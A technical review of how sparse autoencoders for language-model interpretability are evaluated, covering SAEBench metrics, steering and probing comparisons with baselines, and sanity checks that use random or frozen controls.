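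The five metrics on which Matryoshka leads are also not independent of one another. SCR and TPP use the same two datasets, biographies and Amazon reviews, and sparse probing uses both plus three others. Absorption covers only first letters, and RAVEL only cities and Nobel Prize winners. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) later judged SCR and TPP too unreliable to use, which leaves absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Two SAEBench researchers also helped develop Matryoshka SAEs, so an independent replication would be valuable. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs also combined mediocre reconstruction with good latents on artificial data with known features.

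Sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range across architectures, widths and L0 values, so having the best score may mean very little. Gao and colleagues had already called their own version of the metric noisy, even with 61 tasks. The unlearning results are limited because Gemma 2 2B was good enough at only one of the existing test sets for a drop in accuracy to be meaningful. In Gemma Scope, SAEs on the last layer tested in each model scored close to zero at every width, so the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of dictionary.

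Simple baselines also beat SAEs on several of the tasks. In the first-letter test, Chanin and colleagues found no Gemma Scope SAE whose best latent matched a plain logistic regression on the activations. Karvonen and colleagues keep such tasks because they are useful for comparing SAEs with each other. That is reasonable, since a task can show which of two SAEs is better even if a baseline beats both. But a high SAEBench score isn't evidence that an SAE is the best tool for the task being tested.

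### The verdict that the frontier is necessary but not sufficient

Karvonen and colleagues consider the sparsity–fidelity frontier necessary but not sufficient for evaluating SAEs. They think progress on it is valuable but don't expect small gains to produce better representations or better results on other tasks.

The claim that proxy metrics aren't sufficient has good support. BatchTopK has the best sparsity-fidelity frontier at low L0 but far more absorption than Matryoshka, and wider dictionaries usually improve reconstruction while making absorption worse. Neither result depends on SCR or TPP.

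Calling good reconstruction "necessary" is easier to defend if it means only that an SAE must reconstruct the activations reasonably well. A dictionary that leaves out most of what the model represents can't be much use for finding or editing it. The Matryoshka results contradict the stronger claim that the best dictionary must also have the best frontier. Once reconstruction is adequate, further improvement is weak evidence of better latents. SAEBench doesn't establish how much reconstruction is adequate, but Matryoshka SAEs evidently reach that level despite their slightly lower explained variance.

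Karvonen and colleagues also chose not to combine the eight metrics into an overall score. The metrics have different scales and noise levels, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Someone who wants to read latents and someone who wants to edit a model could reasonably prefer different dictionaries from the same suite.

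## Whether interpretable dictionaries are more useful for steering and classification

None of SAEBench's eight metrics measures steering, in which a researcher strengthens a latent to change what the model writes. If people can tell what a latent responds to, they might expect strengthening it to make the model write about that subject. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. Every SAE had about 16,000 latents.

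### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

For each SAE, Wang and colleagues drew 100 random latents and averaged two scores over them. One was SAEBench's automated interpretability score, which depends on how well a language model's description of a latent predicts the texts that activate it. The other was a steering score. To steer with a latent, they added its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the activation vector $x$ while the model answered an instruction:

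$$x' = x + \alpha m\,\mathbf{d}.$$

Here $m$ sets the scale, for instance the latent's maximum activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A judge model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept in the latent's description ($C$), whether it was related to the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

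or zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. For each latent, they tried six strengths on five instructions and used the best strength on five others.

They compared the two scores with Kendall's rank coefficient. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

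$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

so it is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Over all 4,005 pairs, Wang and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

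The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| Approximate L0 | Kendall's coefficient | Share of pairs that agree | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% | 0.85 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so chance produces a coefficient beyond about 0.37 in either direction roughly 5% of the time. The result at an L0 of 50 is too large to be a likely accident, even after allowing for six tests. The negative value at an L0 of 520 could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that more interpretable SAEs steer worse at high L0.

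Even the result at an L0 of 50 is hard to use when choosing between SAEs. The 15 SAEs come from three language models, so 75 of the 105 pairs compare SAEs trained on different models. Qwen's SAEs had the highest average steering score. If they were also easier to describe, this would produce a positive coefficient that wouldn't help someone choose an SAE for Gemma.

The relationship is also positive within each model (0.22 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.46 for Qwen and 0.31 for Gemma 2 9B), so differences between models can't explain all of it. But each of these groups mixes different L0 values, and L0 could affect both scores. Wang and colleagues report no group that holds both the model and L0 fixed, which is the comparison someone choosing an architecture would need.

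The two scores also depend on the same descriptions. One of these was "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". A description this vague makes it hard to predict what activates the latent, and hard for the judge to tell whether steering has worked. A bad description can therefore lower both scores even if the latent responds to something specific. This probably makes the coefficient larger than it would be with perfect descriptions. Measurement noise has the opposite effect, since a random sample of 100 latents may not represent a dictionary of 16,000 well. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The coefficient of 0.298 supports a modest link between interpretability and steering, but not a precise estimate of its strength.

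### The correlation after selecting latents

Wang and colleagues suspected that the link was weak because many latents have little effect on what the model writes. So they selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token after a neutral phrase. They tried several cut-offs for each SAE and kept the subset that steered best. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B.

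They then recomputed Kendall's coefficient and got −0.069, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067. They concluded that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best.

This doesn't follow, because the new coefficient compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not with its steering score after selection. Suppose a more interpretable SAE improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25. The first still steers better, but it gains 100% while the second gains 150%. Interpretability ranks the two SAEs correctly by steering score, both before and after selection, but incorrectly by gain.

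More generally, if $B$ is the score before selection and $A$ is the score after, ranking SAEs by gain is the same as ranking them by

$$\ln A - \ln B.$$

Interpretability is positively related to $B$, which appears here with a minus sign. It would therefore be positively related to the gain only if it were more strongly related, in proportional terms, to the score after selection than to the score before. Models can also rank differently by score and by gain. On average, Qwen had a higher steering score than Gemma 2 2B both before and after selection, but a smaller gain (133% against 147%).

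A coefficient based on the scores after selection would be more informative, but it could also be misleading. Selection weakens correlations even when the underlying relationship is unchanged, as in the earlier example of published SAE variants. If interpretability and steering had a correlation of 0.3 across individual latents, and both were normally distributed, the correlation among the top 10% on steering would be only about 0.13.

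This calculation doesn't apply directly to Wang and colleagues' result, because they kept all 90 SAEs and selected latents within each. But they compared the average interpretability of each SAE's whole sample of latents with the gain from only the selected ones, which is likely to hide any relationship at the level of single latents. The near-zero coefficient is weak evidence that interpretability doesn't matter among the best steering latents. A better test would score each latent on interpretability and steering, and check whether the more interpretable ones steer better.

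### Whether SAE latents help classifiers

To tell whether SAEs are worth using, researchers have to compare them with other methods on the same task, because a ranking of SAEs only compares them with each other. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for probing on 113 binary classification datasets. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another, and picking out basketball players from a list of athletes.

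They expected SAEs to help most when a task was hard to learn from examples. A classifier on the full activation vector has thousands of directions to choose from and can easily fit accidents in the training data. If an SAE already has a latent for the concept, a classifier that uses only a few latents should have less opportunity to go wrong. They therefore tested four difficult conditions as well as the standard one:

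- Little data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% of the examples contain the concept.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels are flipped at random.
- Distribution shift: the test texts differ systematically from the training texts, for instance because they are in another language.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs. They built their SAE classifiers much as SAEBench does for sparse probing, but with 16 or 128 latents. They compared these with five ordinary methods applied to the original activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

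Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a user gets better test results when SAE classifiers are among the available methods. They simulated a user who doesn't know the test results, tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then applies it to the test set. If they had instead trained many SAE classifiers and reported the best test result, they could easily have made SAEs look good.

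With plenty of balanced data, the user would pick an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than without SAEs. With little data or imbalanced classes, the user would pick SAE classifiers on up to 40 tasks, but with no meaningful average gain. Validation data are unreliable when labels are noisy and don't represent the test data under distribution shift, so in these two conditions the researchers compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. The SAE classifier did no better with noisy labels and often did worse under distribution shift.

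One failure under distribution shift involved a single latent that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A person who read only its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in French too. The researchers also tried removing latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task. This helped on two of the three tasks they examined, but by much less than the classifiers had lost under the shift.

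An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE classifiers on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that a weak baseline was partly responsible. When all classifiers used only the last token of each text, SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE classifiers instead used each latent's maximum over all tokens, as in the Anthropic report, but the baseline still used only the last token, the win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that also used all the tokens and learned how to weight them, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on the choice of baseline. The same researchers wrote in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

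The Google DeepMind update by Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that hadn't appeared in training. They had hoped that classifiers on SAE latents would rely less on accidental patterns and generalise better, but these did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were almost perfect. The probes' scores left little room for improvement, so the task couldn't have shown a large advantage for SAEs, but it could still show a disadvantage.

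Smith and colleagues cited this result and parallel work as their reasons for giving fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment". Linear probes took little compute and worked very well, and the SAEs had failed on a practical task where the team thought they should help. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this update and the parallel study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the evidence wasn't fully independent. Still, the two projects used different tasks, and both found that ordinary classifiers were at least as good as SAEs.

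### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting concepts and steering towards them. Wang and colleagues later used its steering score. The benchmark covered 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the test set also included near misses that used a related word in a different sense.

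The concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it, which should have favoured the SAEs. But the descriptions were generated automatically and might be inaccurate, and Wu and colleagues also tested a version in which they used 144 labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
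|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, beat the SAEs at both detection and steering. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept for the two tasks together.

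On detection, most of the SAEs' disadvantage came from bad descriptions. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead raised their AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often had a suitable latent with the wrong description. Even then, the SAEs only about matched a classifier that counts words without using the model's activations.

Better detection didn't lead to better steering, however. The latents chosen with labelled examples steered slightly worse than the ones chosen by description. Linear probes had one of the highest detection scores, but their directions steered worse than both sets of latents. A direction that detects a concept well in the activations can therefore be poor at adding that concept to the model's output. This is a reason to doubt that any classification score, including sparse probing, can predict how well an SAE steers.

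Prompting beats SAE steering by a large margin because developers train these models to follow instructions, and a prompt that asks for a concept is an instruction. The difference in means is a more informative comparison, because it uses the same kind of intervention as an SAE and needs only labelled examples.

### A partial reversal in 2026

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions at least partly explained the SAEs' results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by replacing the automatic descriptions with labels written by people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag them with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B to the tags that best fitted the posts on which each latent fired. Then they dropped rare tags and latents with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best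 matches.

With these latents and labels, SAEs on several forums steered about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, though still worse than prompting. This is a large improvement on the original SAE scores, but part of it comes from a difference in the task. AxBench tested every method on the same fixed list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched latent. They showed that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE can steer towards whatever concept a user chooses. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that simple tags were easier targets than the old descriptions.

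The two studies also tuned the steering strength differently. Wu and colleagues had only five instructions for choosing each strength, while Jørgensen and Hansen had 20 per latent and used cross-validation. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for every concept, as Jørgensen and Hansen did.

In one control experiment, Jørgensen and Hansen compared the latents they had selected with random ones, using the old automatic descriptions for both groups. The selected latents steered better, even when they were selected only for how well they matched a tag and not for their effect on the output. This is evidence that individual latents which track a concept well also tend to steer better. It conflicts with the AxBench result for latents chosen with labelled examples. The most likely reason is that Jørgensen and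 Hansen kept only the best matches, while Wu and colleagues had to pick a latent for every concept, even when the best match was poor.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with an L0 of about 10 steered about as well as less sparse ones. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, though Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a contrast. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability *predicts* steering better among sparse SAEs, not that sparse SAEs steer better.

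### Known and unknown concepts

All of these tasks start with a concept the researcher already has in mind. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this is the wrong test. They accept that SAEs may be a poor way to detect or produce a concept specified in advance, since many other methods can do this, but argue that SAEs are more valuable when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

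Their main example is generating hypotheses from text. Suppose that someone has thousands of news headlines and knows how many clicks each received, but not why some did better. The method works like this:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. Find the latents whose activations best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe those latents. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks".
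4. Label headlines for the concept directly, and check whether the hypothesis holds.

In the work they cite, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models or asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher didn't know surprise was the relevant concept, although surprise itself is familiar to everybody.

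Their other example is from research on how language models produce their answers. A model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Researchers found a unit for "rabbit" already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further interventions supported this. Nobody would have known to train a probe for rabbits at that point. (The researchers used a close relative of the SAE, so this is only indirect evidence for SAEs themselves.)

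Peng and colleagues also explain why faults that ruin a classifier may be tolerable here. A latent for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines is a bad detector, but it can still suggest the right hypothesis, and the researcher no longer needs it after labeling the headlines directly. This is a good argument about false hypotheses, which the labeling can catch, but it is less convincing for missed ones. A latent that fires on only a few of the relevant headlines may not predict clicks well enough to be selected, and then nobody checks the concept. Absorption could therefore still do damage, although it would be harder to notice.

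Kantamneni and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether SAEs help people discover things about a dataset. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Another latent led them to notice that, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI texts ended with a full stop more often, so a classifier could succeed by using punctuation. But they then found that plain logistic regression could lead to the same conclusions. They still thought SAEs might have an advantage, because an SAE can split a classifier's single direction into several separate patterns.

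The distinction between known and unknown concepts therefore explains most of the negative results, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery in general. It also doesn't help people who need to detect something specific. Someone who wants to monitor a model for harmful intent knows the concept in advance, so the relevant comparison is with linear probes. Peng and colleagues recognise that some researchers consider such problems the most important. They don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, where they say results are improving.

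### Losing to baselines and ranking SAEs are separate questions

A comparison with baselines can't show that the proxy metrics fail, although these negative results are sometimes taken as evidence against them. Suppose that logistic regression has an accuracy of 95% on some task, and that three SAEs reach 80%, 85% and 90%, with better reconstruction at a fixed L0 corresponding to higher accuracy. The proxy would then predict the ranking of the SAEs perfectly, even though all three did worse than the baseline. Conversely, all three could beat the baseline while the one with the worst reconstruction did best.

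Testing the proxies requires comparing SAEs with each other. AxBench provides almost no such evidence, because it compared one public SAE per layer with other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues provide more. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, a higher L0 led to better classifiers at a given width, while width made little difference. Both improve reconstruction, so better reconstruction predicted better classifiers when it came from a higher L0, but hardly did when it came from greater width. Sparsity was a bad proxy, since sparser SAEs made worse classifiers.

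They also compared eight types of SAE from Karvonen and colleagues' suite, in order of publication from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka. Newer types did slightly better at probing with 16 latents, but the trend wasn't statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation between types. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they conclude that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about.

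The comparison is only weak evidence for this conclusion. Publication date is a rough substitute for reconstruction quality, since Matryoshka SAEs are the newest but reconstruct slightly worse than BatchTopK. The comparison also uses each type's best result over several L0 values, whereas the sparsity–fidelity frontier compares SAEs at the same L0. With only eight types, it could easily miss a modest benefit from better reconstruction. The data do make it unlikely that the progress in reconstruction since 2023 brought a large improvement in probing.

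The evidence on steering is even less direct, because Wang and colleagues correlated steering with interpretability, not with reconstruction. For discovery, the studies that Peng and colleagues cite compare SAEs with other methods. Testing whether the proxies help with discovery would require running the same search for hypotheses with SAEs that differ in reconstruction but have the same L0, then counting how many hypotheses from each SAE hold up on new data.

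## How dictionaries with random parts score on the same metrics

Another way to test a metric is to apply it to SAEs that have had little opportunity to learn the model's features. If a high score is good evidence of learned features, these SAEs should score much lower than ordinary ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, held parts of each SAE at or near random values and trained the rest. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs in the usual way on language models with random weights, which have no learned features. In both studies, these SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on some metrics.

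### What a null test can show

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such comparisons as hypothesis tests. (The title alludes to a brain-imaging study that seemed to find activity in a dead salmon.) A researcher computes a score on the real network, repeats the whole procedure on $B$ randomised networks, and counts how many of them score at least as well. If that number is $b$, the p-value is

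$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048.

A control's score depends on what the randomisation removes. A researcher can randomise the weights of the whole network or of only one block, rotate the activations at random, or use an early training checkpoint. A control that can still learn a lot may score well even on a metric that is sensitive to learning. A control can also score badly for irrelevant reasons, such as having latents that rarely fire. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which tests SAE latents from two small Pythia models, avoids this problem by using controls with similar firing rates and average activations.

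### Scores of partly frozen SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran an experiment on artificial data, built three controls:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary vectors are random and never change, so only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions are random and never change, so a latent's firing pattern is largely fixed in advance. The firing thresholds and the dictionary still learn.
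- Soft-frozen decoder: the dictionary vectors start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

They trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of web text for each. The dictionaries had 32 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, which is 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The controls had the same training data and settings as the ordinary SAEs. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma's layer 12 at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs:

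| Metric | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| One-latent probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Five-latent probing | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

For automated interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues tested 200 latents from each SAE, using 100 text sequences per latent. Half of the sequences activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). Some of the best soft-frozen and frozen-encoder latents had quite abstract descriptions, such as words expressing kindness.

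According to the abstract, the controls match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (RAVEL score, 0.73 against 0.72). But no single control achieved all of these scores. The control with a fully frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, while the soft-frozen one scored 0.73 on causal editing but only 0.66 on probing. Picking the best control for each metric makes the gaps look smaller than they are for any one control.

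The fully frozen SAEs did considerably worse on several metrics. With JumpReLU instead of BatchTopK, explained variance was 0.85 for the trained SAE but about 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. In the BatchTopK SAE with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability.

The "random" decoder in the table is also only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues drew its vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the vectors tend to point in directions where the activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, explained variance was only 0.43.

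### Small gaps and uninformative tests

Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per metric, covering two architectures, three layers and five versions of the controls. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs are equally good.

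On one-latent probing, trained SAEs scored higher than soft-frozen SAEs in all six comparisons, by about four percentage points on average, but only two of the gaps were significant. With five latents, trained SAEs were again ahead in all six, by about seven points. The advantage is therefore probably real, though small. Differences of a few points are also hard to interpret because Chanin found that SAEBench's metrics vary more than expected when rerun on the same SAE.

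Two of the three layers provide hardly any evidence about RAVEL, because a control can easily match a trained SAE when neither can do the task. On Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. An edit that changed none of the model's answers would score 0 for changing the intended attribute and 1 for leaving the others alone, which averages to 0.5. One Llama control had plainly failed to train, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 50%, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

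On Gemma's layer 12, where the trained SAE could do the task, the fully frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's margin above 0.5, while the soft-frozen decoder kept all of it. RAVEL's apparent failure therefore depends on how much the soft-frozen decoder was able to learn.

### What a soft-frozen decoder can learn

At the limit of its permitted range, a dictionary vector has the form

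$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is its random starting direction and $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$. If it chooses a $u$ close to some feature, the dictionary vector has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. Even the best match among 73,728 random directions would usually reach only about 0.09.

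Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any starting vector is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must perform well by combining nearly fixed random directions. But the calculation only covers whether a dictionary vector could point *exactly* along the feature, and doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6 between them.

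Several latents can also compensate for each other's random parts. If $n$ latents all have $u$ equal to the same feature, and their starting directions are nearly perpendicular, together they can reconstruct a fraction

$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.64/n}$$

of its squared length. One latent captures 36% and ten capture 85%. With 160 latents active per token, an SAE could plausibly afford some of this sharing, although nobody has shown that the soft-frozen SAEs work this way.

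The experiments also suggest that the freedom to move matters. These are the BatchTopK scores on Gemma's layer 12 for decoders that all started from uniformly random directions:

| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Largest angle moved | Explained variance | One-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
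| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | Any | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Allowing a movement of at most 18° recovered more than half of the lost explained variance and about three quarters of the lost RAVEL score. Korznikov and colleagues compare the 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 settings and take the stable probing and RAVEL scores as evidence that these metrics can't detect whether an SAE has learned features. For RAVEL, the comparison with the fully frozen decoder suggests the opposite. One-latent probing fits their conclusion better, since that score barely changes with the angle limit until the limit is removed.

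They introduced the soft-frozen control after observing what they call lazy training. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its dictionary vectors were still close to their starting directions. But in 2,304 dimensions, a vector can stay close to its random starting direction and still end up much closer to a feature than it would be by chance.

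Automated interpretability and sparse probing use the latents' activations, which the encoder computes, and don't use the dictionary vectors directly. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn to fire on the right texts even if its dictionary vectors are poor. This makes the frozen encoder the stricter control for these two metrics, and it scored worse than the trained SAE on both. Its probing accuracy of 0.64 is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from the best single coordinate of the residual stream at the same layer.

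As of October 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* appears to have no published reply. Its narrower conclusion, that good scores on these metrics don't guarantee a meaningful dictionary, holds despite these objections. At the permitted limit, a soft-frozen dictionary vector is still 64% random by squared length, yet its latents are nearly as easy to describe as those of a trained SAE. A good description of when a latent fires is thus weak evidence about its dictionary vector. Steering uses the dictionary vector, so this may be one reason Wang and colleagues found only a modest link between interpretability and steering. But the results don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random dictionaries, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs.

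### SAEs on random transformers

Heap and colleagues left the SAE alone and removed the learning from the language model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in several versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
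- the model at the start of its training;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looks different every time it occurs.

Heap and colleagues expected automated interpretability to perform at chance on the last version, because it destroys the text itself. For each SAE, a language model described 100 random latents. The judge then saw text with certain tokens marked and decided whether those tokens activated the latent.

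The judge did little better than chance when each token's embedding was freshly sampled noise. But on Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the randomised models overlapped with those for the trained one. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and randomised models than between either of them and the noise version. The interpretability gap between trained and randomised models was larger for the smallest model. This fits an earlier result in which Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its automated scores.

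Heap and colleagues could not make the same comparison for loss recovered. The formula divides by the loss added when the model's activations are zeroed, and this number has no useful meaning for a random model, which predicts text badly with or without its activations.

Random transformers can give interpretable latents because they preserve a lot of information about their input. Every occurrence of "papers" starts with the same embedding, and a random network doesn't erase it. The SAEs on Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000 latents, and the model's vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens, so every token could have its own latent. Many latents in the randomised models did respond to a single token, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". These latents are easy to describe accurately, but they only show which word is present.

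Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens. If a fraction $p_t$ of the latent's total activation on its top examples falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation evenly between eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$. Average entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but stayed lower in the randomised models. On Pythia-6.9B, random-model latents that fired on a wide variety of tokens tended to have poor descriptions, while some trained-model latents that did so had good ones. The average interpretability score doesn't show this difference. But entropy alone doesn't measure quality, because it was highest for the version with pure noise as input.

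There is also a simple mathematical reason to expect sparse structure in a random network. If the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with $z$ sparse, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sum of equally few directions with the same activations. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with ReLU may even make their input look sparser, including when the input was unstructured noise. They left open which of these effects matters more in transformers.

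The choice of scoring method may explain part of the result. According to a comment on the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other researchers replied on Twitter that the results were valid but partly due to the automated interpretability pipeline. Heap and colleagues' own tests also suggest that the score is lenient. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with a tiny dictionary and only four latents active per token reconstructed much less accurately than the full-sized SAEs but scored similarly on interpretability.

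This control supports a different conclusion than a frozen SAE does. The SAEs on random transformers were fully trained, and they may have correctly found the structure that was there. Their scores show that an interpretable latent may represent a property of the text already present in the input, rather than anything the language model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models find only such properties.

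### A random control in medical imaging

In medical imaging, a similar control clearly separated two kinds of metric. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs on the outputs of BiomedParse, a biomedical image model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one, using 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. The control was a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Wesp and colleagues tried 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity for each model.

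| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (R²) | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| Classification AUC, best SAE | about 0.82 | about 0.85 | 0.651 |
| Monosemanticity score | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |

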